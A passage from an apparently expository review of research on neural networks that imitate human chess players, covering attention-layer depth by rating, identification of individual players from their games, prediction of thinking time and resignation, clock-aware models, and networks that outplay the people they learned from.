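Unused knowledge also doesn't show that a network has a player model. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the moves that Leela Chess Zero would choose after each of its 15 layers. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the move from a middle layer was right but the final output was wrong. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the late layers favored safer play. Steering the network away from that preference recovered 71.7% of these solutions. Leela had learned by self-play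 and received no rating, so it was not overriding good moves to imitate a player.

### Deeper layers at higher ratings

Litman (2026) looked for the effect of the rating inside Maia-3 in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*. The medium version of Maia-3 has eight layers, each with 16 *attention heads*, units that move information between squares. Litman removed the 128 heads one at a time and recorded how much the network's score for a particular move changed, then averaged the heads' layer numbers, giving more weight to heads whose removal changed the score more.

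Suppose that only two heads matter. Removing the one in layer 2 changes a move's score by 0.6 at any rating. Removing the one in layer 6 changes it by 0.2 at a rating of 700 and by 0.6 at 2500. The average depth is

(2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 3 at 700

(2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.6) / 1.2 = 4 at 2500

The average moves one layer deeper, although the early head contributes as much as before.

Litman began with forks in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. He used only positions in which the fork was Maia-3's top choice at every rating, so he was always measuring the move the network would play. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth increased by 0.52 layers for pawn and rook forks, 0.55 for bishop forks and 0.88 for knight forks. It rose at each of the 18 steps of 100 points for all four pieces. He found no comparable shift when he randomly shuffled the ratings 1,000 times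 per piece.

The increase was very uneven. More than half of the shift for knight forks came between ratings of 700 and 1100, even though Maia-3's rating input changes by the same amount at every step.

A stronger network assigns a higher probability to good moves, which might have produced the result. Litman checked this with moves that become less probable in Maia-3 as the rating rises. The most probable alternative to the fork fell from a probability of about 0.14 to between 0.06 and 0.09, depending on the piece, but still moved 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper. The most probable blunder moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. Quiet moves, which attack and capture nothing, shifted too. So a higher rating makes deeper heads matter more for moves in general, with an additional effect for forks.

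He also measured the score of the fork after each layer, without removing anything, and found the point at which the score passed 75% of its final value. That point also came later at higher ratings.

For knight forks, a head in the third layer contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two heads in later layers became four to eight times as influential as the rating rose, and accounted for 30% of the total effect at 2500. Litman concludes that the network uses the same early computation at all ratings and also uses more specialized heads at higher ones.

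Removing a head shows that it matters, but is a poor guide to what it does. Litman's *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026) reports that the most distinctive role of one head in the smallest Maia-3 is to lower the scores of pointless knight moves. He had earlier taken this head for a fork detector because removing it sharply lowered the scores of knight forks, but it hardly affected pawn forks.

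The experiments also can't show whether the later heads stop detecting forks at low ratings or still detect them but have less influence on the move. In the first case, Maia-3 has the relevant knowledge in its weights but does not apply it to the position. In the second, it detects the fork but makes little use of it, as Jiao and colleagues propose for Maia-2. Probing the output of those heads at several ratings could distinguish the two cases.

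### The comparison with human planning

Litman notes that the direction of the shift matches a finding about people in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). The study used a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. Thirty people played against computers in five sessions. The researchers estimated how far ahead people planned by fitting each person's moves with a model that evaluates positions, searches ahead and sometimes overlooks features of the board.

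With practice, the players planned further ahead and gained 90 Elo points on average. The researchers estimated that 36 of those points came from deeper planning, 46 from overlooking less, and none from better judgment of positions. In another experiment, people with more time per move planned further ahead without playing any better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

The resemblance to Maia-3 is loose, because a network layer does not correspond to a move of look-ahead. If the deeper heads were used for planning, moves that require more planning should shift further. Litman tested this with puzzles, comparing the shift for each solution with the shift for the network's best other move. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move and 0.12 for checkmates in three, with overlapping margins of error. It was close to zero for sacrifices, which usually bring an advantage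 only several moves later.

One of the later heads that matter more at high ratings mainly connects valuable pieces to the squares from which a knight could fork them. This looks more like recognizing a pattern than calculating ahead. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) notes that psychologists have long debated which of the two accounts for most expertise, so Litman's result could just as well be compared with the pattern-recognition side of that debate.

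The finding about oversights may be more relevant to Maia-2. A weak player can understand many of the 172 concepts, such as a piece with too few defenders. When such a player leaves the piece to be captured, it may usually be because they did not look. A network that encodes the threat but predicts a move that does not address it would then closely resemble the player. A coach's hint might correct the player's mistake, much as amplifying the right features corrected Maia-2's.

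Real novices also lack knowledge. In a sample of 1,000 people who played four-in-a-row on a mobile app, players at first judged positions less well than laboratory participants did, then improved with practice. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect that chess experts also know about features of a position that other players have yet to learn. Maia-2 uses the same weights to predict the moves of both groups, so it can't lack information about those features in the way a novice does.

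### Expert knowledge with a rule for human error

Maia-2 receives the rating as an input, so it only has to learn how ratings affect play. The results suggest that it uses much of the same chess knowledge for players of every level and also learns when players of a given rating will fail to apply it. Its predictions of these failures must depend on the position as well as the rating, since weak players notice some threats and miss others. Chess-GPT may do something similar with a skill level that it infers rather than receives, since it played better after Karvonen added the skill vector.

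When given a low rating, Maia-2 can have information about a threat and still predict that the player will miss it. A tutor would need both the information and the prediction to give a useful warning, and an opponent could use them to set traps. A copy of a novice's mind would contain the novice's gaps and false beliefs, so no better move could be recovered from it.

The difference matters to anyone who uses a network as a simulated student. Jiao and colleagues warn that reproducing a novice's mistakes does not show that the simulation has the novice's state of knowledge. A good test would be to ask players rated 1100 to point out the threatened pieces in these positions. If they can, they have the same unused knowledge as Maia-2; otherwise, Maia-2 is predicting the errors of players who lack information it encodes.

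The study also shows how a test can underestimate what an AI system can do. Someone who tested Maia-2 only at its lowest rating would conclude that it could not solve any of the 1.15 million positions, even though it solves them all when given a different input. Jiao and colleagues therefore recommend testing models under varied conditions and checking whether small interventions bring out better performance. They do not claim that large language models work in the same way, or that a model that gives weak answers is deliberately hiding its ability.

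## Recognizing and imitating individual players

Given the same position and ratings, Maia-2 makes the same prediction for everyone. But two players rated 1500 may choose different openings, fall into different traps and enjoy different kinds of positions. Researchers call identifying people from their decisions alone *behavioral stylometry*, and its success rate indicates how much of this individuality can be detected in game records.

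### Matching a player to a set of games

*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adapted a method for recognizing speakers by their voices. The network turns each of a player's moves into 320 numbers, using the board before and after the move. A transformer then combines the moves of one game into a "game vector" of 512 numbers, and the average of a person's game vectors is their player vector.

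The researchers trained the network on 63.7 million Lichess games by 16,181 players, in batches of 20 games from each of 40 players. The loss was low when a game's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the average vector of that player's other games, and away from the average vectors of the other 39 players.

To identify a player, the network computes a vector from 100 of their games and compares it with each candidate's vector, computed from 100 other games. It picks the candidate with the highest *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the unknown player's vector were (3, 4), a candidate at (4, 3) would score 24/25 = 0.96 and one at (5, 0) would score 15/25 = 0.6.

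The main test had 2,844 candidates, all with at least 10,000 games on Lichess. The network identified 98% of players from whole games and 86% from move 15 onward. It was equally accurate for people whose games were not used to train it. In a larger pool of 41,184 people, some with as few as 1,000 games, accuracy from move 15 onward fell to 54%.

Differences in strength explain little of this success. Among 522 players rated between 1900 and 1999, the network identified the player correctly 92.5% of the time from move 15 onward, although the smaller pool made the task easier.

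### What the openings reveal

People memorize openings and repeat them. A simple program that compared only the first five moves of each player's games identified 93% of the 2,844 candidates, so a program can reach most of the 98% accuracy without examining any decision made in an unfamiliar position.

Starting at move 15 doesn't fully remove the opening's influence, because the arrangement of the pieces still reflects how the game began. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues plotted vectors computed only from later moves, the vectors clustered by White's first move. The researchers also trained a version of the network using only moves from 15 onward. It identified 39% of players in a pool of 232, about 90 times the rate for guessing, compared with 99% for the main network on the same task.

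The method was also much weaker on leading players, perhaps because it had trained on amateurs. Using only moves from the 15th onward, it identified 31% of 408 leading players in a pool of 2,157. With whole games it identified 55%, while the program that compared five opening moves identified 65%.

### A separate network for each person

A player vector can identify someone but can't choose a move. In the earlier *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) built models that do both. They took the Maia network for players rated 1900 and trained a separate copy on the games of each of 400 people who had each played at least 20,000 games. They also tried the method on people with fewer games. The table shows the percentage of moves each network matched, leaving out the first five moves by each side.

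| Games played by the person | Closest Maia network | Personal network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7 | 49.7 |
| 5,000 | 53.2 | 55.0 |
| 10,000 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| 20,000 | 52.4 | 56.4 |
| 40,000 | 52.8 | 58.0 |

With 1,000 games, the personal network did worse than Maia, probably because it memorized details that did not recur. For the 400 main players, the personal networks gained 4 to 5 percentage points on average. They predicted moves of every quality better, from the best move to serious blunders. They were also slightly more accurate on games from a later month than on the ordinary test games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, describes later games by the same person as the test of whether an individual model remains useful.

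To identify a player, the researchers ran all 400 networks on 100 of the player's games and picked the one that predicted the most moves correctly. This identified the right player 98% of the time with whole games and 55% of the time with only the moves after each side's first 15.

A rough calculation shows how a difference of 5 percentage points can identify a player. Suppose each game provides 30 moves, and the right network predicts 55% of them while every other network predicts 50%. Over 100 games, the right network averages 1,650 correct predictions and each wrong one averages 1,500. If the predictions are independent, the lead of 150 has a standard deviation of about 39, and the chance that any of the 399 wrong networks comes out ahead is about 2%.

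In a single game the lead would average 1.5 moves, with a standard deviation of about 4, so one game is weak evidence of who is playing. Networks like Chess-GPT receive one game at a time, without names, so they have far less opportunity to learn to recognize individuals than the networks described here, whose training data grouped games by player.

### Modeling a person from twenty games

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which takes about 1,000 hours. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) presents Maia4All, a system that reduced the number of games needed to imitate a player from 5,000 to about 20.

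They first gave Maia-2 a separate embedding for each of a set of "prototypes", players with long game histories drawn from all 11 rating levels, and trained the whole network on these players' games. A second network then compares a newcomer's moves with those of the prototypes. The newcomer's embedding starts as a weighted average of the embeddings of the most similar prototypes, for example 0.7 times one plus 0.3 times another. Further training on the newcomer's games adjusts only this embedding.

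With 20 games per person, Maia4All matched 53.2% of the moves in the newcomers' later games, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. With 500 games it reached 53.7%. Adjusting Maia-2 without prototypes gave only 51.9% with 20 games. Starting from the newcomer's rating instead of similar prototypes gave 52.5%, so the search for similar players helps.

Some of the improvement may still come from the extra training data in the prototypes' games, which could help with any player. Giving every newcomer the average embedding of the prototypes at their level would show how much of the gain depends on the individual.

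The matching network can also identify individual players. Given 20 games with each side's first five moves removed, it recognized 89% of the prototype players in a pool of 1,100. This was easier than identifying unfamiliar players, because the network had trained on these players and their ratings varied widely.

*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) modeled 47,864 chess players with one network. Each player has a *style vector* of 256 numbers, which controls how strongly the network applies a shared set of small changes to its weights. The style vectors raised average move-matching accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%.

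To identify a player, the researchers fitted a new style vector to 100 games and looked for the most similar one on file. This identified the correct player 94.4% of the time among all 47,864 players, and 87.6% of the time among 10,000 players who were new to the network. Both figures appear to come from games with the opening moves included. The method also identified 86.7% of players in a pool of 2,000 from Rocket League, a video game in which cars play soccer. Individual style is therefore detectable outside chess too, although Rocket League records may also show whether a player uses a keyboard or a controller.

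### Recurring mistakes and preferences

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young and colleagues repeated their identification test using only blunders. Accuracy rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, and they concluded that mistakes are the most distinctive moves.

That difference is two or three of the 400 players. The 98.3% figure also comes from whole games, so the blunders probably include opening errors. A player who opens hundreds of games with the same unsound gambit would be easy to recognize by that mistake alone. Repeating the test with only blunders from later in the game would show whether people also have characteristic errors in unfamiliar positions.

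The size of a player's mistakes is little help in identifying the player. A classifier given only how much each move worsened the player's position was right at most 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.25% for guessing. Players must therefore be identifiable by which mistakes they make or where they make them.

Omi and colleagues provide the best evidence for preferences that don't depend on openings. They had models of different players choose moves in the same positions, so the players' favorite openings could not affect which positions each model was given. They then used Stockfish's hand-written formulas to measure how the moves affected features such as danger to the king, and found clear differences between the models.

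The researchers then averaged the style vectors of players who scored unusually high on one feature and subtracted the average for all players, much as Karvonen built his skill vector. Adding this difference to 2,000 other players' vectors increased that feature in their models' play and changed other features only modestly.

None of these experiments isolates choices between equally good moves. But when a player chose Stockfish's top move, the personal Maia networks predicted it more often than the ordinary networks did, so people differ in the good moves they find or prefer. A direct test would try to identify players using only positions where an engine rates several moves as equal.

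### Champions and grandmasters

Models of individual elite players have been less successful. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) gave Maia-2 an embedding for each of 16 twentieth-century champions and kept the rest of the network fixed. Average move-prediction accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.5%. In the Maia4All experiments, adjusting Maia-2 directly improved accuracy for amateurs by a similarly small amount, so the small gain for champions may be due as much to the method as to the difficulty of predicting their moves.

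Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that move-matching is a poor measure of style because it penalizes a model for choosing a move that the player might have made but didn't. They reduced every move to a point on a two-dimensional map and compared the distributions of the points. By this measure, each champion's games always resembled each other more than they resembled another champion's games. But players from the same era also looked alike, so the map may partly reflect changes in opening theory.

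Adding a tree search brought the models closer to the champions on the map, but the share of the champions' moves they matched fell to 26.3%. The researchers acknowledge that search may simply have spread the points more evenly. A model that matches so few of a champion's moves has at best captured the general character of the champion's games.

Another way to test a model of a person is to see how it behaves against a model of someone else. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) did this for eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Hanna trained a network with the Maia-3 architecture on games without any of the eight, then fitted a vector to each player's games against opponents outside the group. Each player's own vector predicted their moves better than the other seven vectors did, but it raised the probability of the move they played by less than 1% in relative terms.

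Hanna then had the models play 10,000 games for each of the 28 pairs of players and compared them with 1,609 real games between the same players. He measured the difference in openings on a scale from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no overlap. One type of model, which adds a personal score to each of the five most probable moves, reduced the difference from 0.555 to 0.437. Even a perfect model would have scored about 0.32, because each pair had so few real games. The correct assignment of the eight vectors to the eight players matched the real openings better than any of the other 40,319 possible assignments.

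The same models were no better than impersonal ones at predicting how often each player won, drew or lost. A second type, which replaces the rating embedding with a personal one, predicted results slightly better but hardly changed the openings. Both types leave out resignations and agreed draws, which matter at this level.

### Privacy and models that act like a particular person

Stylometry could link an anonymous account to a known player. Strong players sometimes use such accounts to try out ideas in secret, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that many of them would be surprised by how little data is needed to identify them. Changing openings offers some protection. When the researchers split one person's games as White into those that began with the king's pawn and those that began with the queen's pawn, the average vectors of the two groups were as far apart as those of different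 people.

Identifying someone in practice would be harder than in these tests, where the unknown player was always among the candidates. An investigator would have to recognize when no candidate matched. The researchers also divided each player's games at random, so both sets came from the same years. Games from an old account and a new one might differ more.

Other concerns arise when a model can imitate a person as well as identify them. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a mimetic model as an algorithm that learns from one person's data and simulates what they would do in new situations. Someone else can build and operate the model without that person knowing it exists.

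In their chess example, a player prepares for a tournament with a model of a future opponent. The player could try a move, see the model's reply, take the move back and try another, or have a superhuman engine search for the opponent's weaknesses. Players already study their opponents' published games, and nobody has shown that practicing against a model works better. If it does, players without access to such models would be at a disadvantage.

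Rehearsing with a model of someone could also help a person manipulate a job interviewer or a date. People who probe for another person's weaknesses face to face reveal something about themselves, but with a model they can experiment unseen. McIlroy-Young and colleagues question whether the data being public is enough to justify this without the person's consent.

A model might also replace the person it imitates. Chess champions have charged up to tens of thousands of dollars for a single game, and a convincing imitation could reduce what people will pay. But a coach could also use a model of themselves to play practice games with many students at once. The model's mistakes could harm the person's reputation, and this risk may grow as models improve, because people are more likely to attribute an accurate model's errors to the person.

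Existing chess models are still poor substitutes for a particular player. Even the personal networks with the most data mispredict about four moves in ten, although some of those errors reflect people's own inconsistency. Hanna's results suggest that a model could help a grandmaster prepare for a match by predicting the opponent's openings, but would be of little use for predicting the winner.

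## Predicting thinking time, resignation and play under clock pressure

Hanna's simulated grandmasters never resign, and most of the other engines described so far also only choose moves. Part of their accuracy comes from good chess, because people often find the best move. But a program built only to maximize its results would never resign, because playing on can't turn out worse than a certain loss. People do resign, at a point that depends on manners, mood and how likely a comeback seems to them. They also choose how long to think about each move, since the rules limit only each player's total time. Thinking times and resignations should therefore be a better test than moves of whether a network has learned about people.

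The test isn't perfect. Some positions take nearly everyone a long time, so a network could predict much of human thinking time from the board without distinguishing between players.

### How Allie represents a game

Allie, the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on Lichess blitz games, works like a language model with moves in place of words. Its vocabulary contains the 1,968 possible moves, each named by its starting and ending squares, and a few special entries, including one for resignation. Allie therefore assigns a probability to resigning as it does to any move. The input for each game begins with the time control (how much time each player gets) and both players' ratings, but it does not include the time left on the clock.

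Three output layers use the same final activations to predict the next move, the player's thinking time in seconds, and the result, from −1 for a Black win to 1 for a White win. Written out for a single move, the three-part training loss is

−log p + (t′ − t)² + (v′ − v)²

where p is the probability Allie gave the move played, t′ and t are the predicted and actual thinking times, and v′ and v are the predicted and actual results. Suppose Allie gives a move a probability of 0.5, predicts 4 seconds when the player took 6, and predicts a result of 0.2 in a game that White won. The three parts are 0.69, 4 and 0.64.

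Squared error is lowest when a model predicts the average thinking time. If 80% of players answer a threat in 1 second and 20% think for 11, the best prediction is 3 seconds, although nobody takes 3 seconds. This makes very long thinking times hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that Allie tended to predict shorter times than people took, probably because people play most blitz moves in under 5 seconds.

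### How well it predicts thinking time and resignation

Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.697 with the real ones, so they account for about half of the variation in how long people think (0.697² ≈ 0.49). No earlier chess engine predicted thinking times, so Zhang and colleagues had nothing to compare this result with. A rule based only on the move number and the time control would be a useful baseline, since people usually play their openings quickly.

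Allie resigns if resignation is more probable than any legal move and the predicted result is below −0.9 from its own side. Under this rule, it resigned in 86.4% of the positions in which people had resigned and in 0.1% of the others. Even that 0.1% matters because resignations are rare. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026), which tests a different network, uses a later Lichess test set in which they make up about 0.5% of positions. At that rate, 100,000 positions would include 500 resignations. Allie would predict 432 of them and also resign in about 100 positions where people had not, so roughly four in five of its resignations would be correct.

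Dziwniel and Lu's network did much worse. It predicted 45% of resignations, and only 29% of its resignation predictions were correct. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Dziwniel and Lu included very fast games and play in time trouble. They also made each resignation count 20 times in training, which encourages false alarms.

Neither study shows how much of this success depends on the player. A simple rule, such as resigning when a queen behind, might predict many resignations from the board alone. People who played against Allie also disagreed about how it resigns. A player rated 1640 wrote that it resigned exactly when a human would, while another rated 1940 had never managed to make it resign.

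Allie did not learn from game records alone. Zhang and colleagues started from the weights of GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI language model, and replaced only the part that represents individual words, so some of what Allie uses to predict people could come from human writing. They varied the amount of data, the training time and the size of the network, but did not report a version that started from random weights. Language training doesn't seem essential for predicting thinking times, since Dziwniel and Lu's network predicts them using the Maia-3 architecture and learned from Lichess games.

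### What thinking time reflects

Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, asked whether people think longer when thinking is more useful. They used Stockfish to analyze 12.5 million Lichess games, comparing the move it chose after looking one half-move ahead with the best move from a much deeper search. They defined the benefit of thinking as the difference between the two moves' chances of winning.

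In the queen-trap position, capturing the pawn looks best at first glance. If capturing gives a 25% chance of winning and retreating gives 55%, thinking long enough to choose the retreat adds 30 percentage points. Thinking would add nothing if the retreat had already looked best.

Players thought longer when the benefit was greater. As the benefit rose from 0 to 40 percentage points, average thinking time increased by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The link was somewhat stronger for higher-rated players, so how players divide their time contains some information about their skill.

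But players can't know the benefit before they have done the thinking. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good and a closer look could change their order. The expected benefit explained thinking times better, and people thought longer when it was high even if the first choice turned out to be right.

Thinking also uses up the clock, which lowers a player's chance of winning. To measure this effect, Russek and colleagues compared how often players won from equally good positions with different amounts of time left. Each further second used lowered the chance of winning by more than the last, especially when little time remained. A player who weighed this loss against the benefit of thinking would speed up as the clock ran down. People sped up less than such a player would, and they were slowest in the middle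 of the game. Their speed also depended on the format of the game, even for equally good positions with the same time left. A program could work out sensible time management from the rules and its chances of winning, but it would need human records to learn how people depart from it.

An engine's evaluation also misses some of what people find difficult. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) examines 1,660 positions that players reached a total of 15.7 million times. It reports that when an engine rates a position as equal but one side does worse in practice, players on that side thought about 67% longer than players on the other. Close choices also take time. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), which examines 1,000 blitz games by players rated 2000 or higher, finds that players thought longest when the best move was about a tenth of a pawn better than the second best.

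### Searching for as long as a person would think

Zhang and colleagues used the predicted thinking time to decide how far Allie should search. Before each move, the program simulates

N = c × t′

lines of play, rounded down, where t′ is the predicted thinking time in seconds and c is a constant. If c were 10, Allie would simulate 10 lines in a position where a person would think for 1 second and 120 where a person would think for 12. The search relies on Allie's own predictions of moves and results, and a KL penalty keeps its choices close to the moves people would make.

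They tested this in 7,483 blitz games on Lichess against 2,412 people. To measure how well each version matched its opponents, they grouped the opponents into bands of 200 rating points and used the program's score against each band to estimate its rating. For example, a program that scored 75% against players with an average rating of 1500 would have an estimated rating of 1693, 193 points above theirs.

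| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Estimated rating against 1100-rated players | Estimated rating against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Maia, using the closest rating band | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie set to 2500, always playing its top move | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |

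Both kinds of search simulated an average of 50 lines per move, so the adaptive version gained its extra 210 points against the strongest players by spreading those simulations unevenly across moves. It didn't predict human moves any better than fixed search did. Against the weakest players, search was a slight disadvantage, and the version without it came closest to its opponents' level.

Zhang and colleagues did not try allocating the same amount of search by another signal, such as how evenly Allie's probabilities were spread over the moves, so the study doesn't show that human thinking time is the best guide to where a program should search. If another signal worked equally well, predicted thinking time might be useful only because it indicates difficult positions.

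In a survey after the games, 28.9% of respondents strongly agreed that Allie played like a human, compared with 24.8% for Maia. Everyone knew the opponent was a program, which may have influenced their answers. Several complained that Allie took too long when only one move made sense. One player noticed that it waited a few seconds before capturing a rook at the end of a combination, whereas a person would have planned the capture a move earlier and played it at once.

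### Estimating a rating from the clock

If strong and weak players use their time differently, clock times should help a network estimate a player's rating. *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM* (Omori and Tadepalli, 2024) tested this with 1.2 million Lichess games. The network's average error was 182 rating points with clock times and 239 without them. Always guessing the mean rating gave an error of 346.

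Clock times helped most in fast games. In bullet, where players typically have one or two minutes for the whole game, adding them reduced the error from 274 points to 182, compared with a reduction from 207 to 182 in rapid games. In the very fastest games, the network without clock times had an error of 269, worse than the 250 from guessing the mean. It had no direct information about time pressure and may have treated rushed moves as weak ones.

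Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the format of the game rather than how each player used the time. Training a network on the time control, without the time left after each move, would separate the two effects. The full network also failed badly on some unusual players. In one bullet game between players rated 2922 and 3163, it estimated their ratings at 1459 and 1460, close to the average for all players.

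### Are hurried moves random?

Most research on predicting human moves leaves out play in time trouble. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg excluded moves by players with less than 30 seconds left, to avoid cases where the players were "making random moves". They also excluded bullet games, in which players often care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves. Monroe and colleagues removed such play from both Maia-3's training data and its test. Zhang and colleagues left out such moves only when measuring how often Allie matched people's choices.

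Thirty seconds may be a cautious limit. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out perfect play, so mistakes can be identified with certainty. In games with three minutes per player, the error rate hardly changed until about 10 seconds remained, then rose sharply. Time pressure could start to matter earlier in positions with more pieces.

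The position predicted mistakes much better than the clock did. On a balanced set of mistakes and correct moves, a classifier that used features of the position was right 75% of the time. A classifier that used only the players' ratings was right 55% of the time, and one that used only the time left was right 53% of the time. Adding ratings and time to the position features didn't improve the result. In fairly safe positions, weak players with 5 to 8 seconds left made fewer mistakes than strong players with about 50 seconds left made in dangerous positions.

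Anderson and colleagues also found that players who spent longer on a move were more likely to make a mistake, even in the same position. A long think seems to mean that the player doesn't know what to do. Thinking time therefore provides information about the player that the position and rating don't.

Hurried moves are worse, but they are not random. Dziwniel and Lu's network matched 59% of human moves when players had less than 5% of their starting time left, far more than any network could match if the moves were random. It matched 55% when players had more than half their starting time left, but this comparison makes hurried moves look more predictable because they tend to come late in the game, when there are often fewer sensible choices.

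### Networks that receive the clock

Two networks from 2026 take the time left as an input. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) trained a small network on rapid games, with and without information about the clock. Clock information raised move-matching accuracy by 2.4 percentage points overall, and by at least 2 points at every rating level.

Dziwniel and Lu included faster games. Their network receives the time control, both players' remaining time and the thinking times for the last eight half-moves. It was only 0.7 points more accurate overall than a nearly identical network without clock information, but 2.5 points more accurate when players had less than 5% of their time left. The clock information helped more with strong players, perhaps because they respond to the clock more systematically.

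Giving the network the clock made a clearer difference to its mistakes. When human players had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. The network with the clock blundered on 11.4%, and the one without it on 9.5%. A network without the clock learns an average of relaxed and hurried play, so its moves were slightly too weak when players had plenty of time and too strong when they had little.

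Dziwniel and Lu then gave the first network the same positions with clock inputs showing that the player had plenty of time. Its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. The rate must therefore depend on the clock inputs, and not only on the kinds of position that arise in time trouble. But the new inputs changed both the time left and the player's recent thinking times, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

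Kumar S reports that Otter predicts too few blunders and attributes this to learning from human moves, since blunders are rare. Dziwniel and Lu's result suggests that such training doesn't have to have this effect. They sampled moves from the network's probabilities, whereas Otter's accuracy depends on its single most probable move. If one player in ten makes a particular blunder in a position, a network can correctly give that blunder a probability of 10% and still rank another move first.

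Clock information also improved predictions of thinking time. With less than 5% of their time left, people took 1.2 seconds per move on average. Dziwniel and Lu's network predicted 1.3 seconds with the clock and 3.1 without it. Unlike Allie, it predicts a separate time for each possible move, so it can predict a short time for a recapture and a long one for a sacrifice in the same position. Its average error was 2.33 seconds when it was given the move the person chose, and 2.43 when it averaged over the moves it predicted as likely. A program that chooses its move first could use these predictions to avoid the long pauses before obvious moves that bothered Allie's opponents, though Dziwniel and Lu have not yet tested theirs against people.

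## Networks that outplay the people whose games they learned from

Some networks trained to predict human moves play much better than the people they learned from, even though they also predict human blunders. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Allie) use the title word for a model that outperforms every person who produced its training data. They argue that choosing the most probable move works like taking a vote among many weak players, which can cancel out their individual mistakes.

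### Why copying is not enough

Suppose that k people supplied the training data, and that person i plays move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). *Transcendence* assumes that one of these people, chosen at random, supplies the move for each position. A network that learns such data perfectly gives every move the average of the people's probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y|x)

A reward measures how good each move is, for example by the chance of winning after it, and R(f) is the average reward that a policy f earns over a set of test positions. The network transcends its teachers if

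R(network) > max R(fᵢ)

so it has to beat the best of them, which is harder than beating their average.

A network that samples its moves from f̄, the average of the k players' move distributions, can't outplay the best of them. It plays like each player 1/k of the time, so its reward is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. If three players find the best move in 30%, 40% and 50% of positions, a network that imitates the group perfectly finds it in 40%.

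Low-temperature sampling removes this limit. As the temperature approaches zero, the network almost always plays the move with the highest average probability across its teachers, which is the move that would win a vote among them. The researchers call this a majority vote, though the winner needs only more votes than any other move. They prove that a network beats its best teacher at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always playing the vote's winner would beat that teacher.

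The result of the vote depends on whether people make different mistakes or the same one. In one invented position, players find the best move half the time and otherwise choose evenly among five mistakes. In another, 45% of players fall for the same trap, 40% find the best move, and the remaining 15% are split evenly among three other mistakes. The table gives the probability that a network trained on these players finds the best move.

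| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | Shared trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 43% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

When players' mistakes are scattered across many moves, the most common move is always the best one, even though each player finds it only half the time. If players make the same mistake more often than they find the best move, a network that picks the most common move is always wrong and plays worse than the people it learned from. Lowering the sampling temperature slightly still helps in that case, because it makes the rare mistakes less likely before the shared mistake starts to displace the best move.

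If a game contained only these two kinds of position, the network would be 50 percentage points more likely than the players it learned from to find the best move in each position with scattered mistakes, and 40 points less likely in each trap. It would find more best moves overall as long as traps made up less than five-ninths of the positions. The threshold for winning more games would be lower if mistakes in traps did more damage than other mistakes.

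*Transcendence* proves that the vote works for a single player who knows the best move but sometimes plays a random one instead. The best move is then always the most probable, so a network that plays the most probable move outplays its teacher. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) uses a similar model of a teacher who makes small random errors, and gives typos in human text as an example.

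The vote also works for a group of specialists. For example, four players might each know the best move in a different quarter of all positions and choose at random among 20 legal moves in the rest. In every position, the best move then has an average probability of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.29, and each other move has 0.04. The vote therefore always picks the best move, though each specialist finds it in only 29% of positions. Real players don't choose at random in positions they don't know, so only experiments can show whether their mistakes are spread over enough different moves for the vote to work.

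### Experiments with capped ratings

The researchers trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games from 2023. They called the networks ChessFormer, a name unrelated to the Chessformer architecture behind Maia-3. ChessFormer 1000 learned only from players rated up to 1000, and two other networks had rating caps of 1300 and 1500. Like Chess-GPT, whose code the researchers adapted, the networks read the text of each game one character at a time and were not given ratings or a picture of the board.

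Each network played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. The researchers had already rated those levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142 through games against Maia engines on Lichess. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

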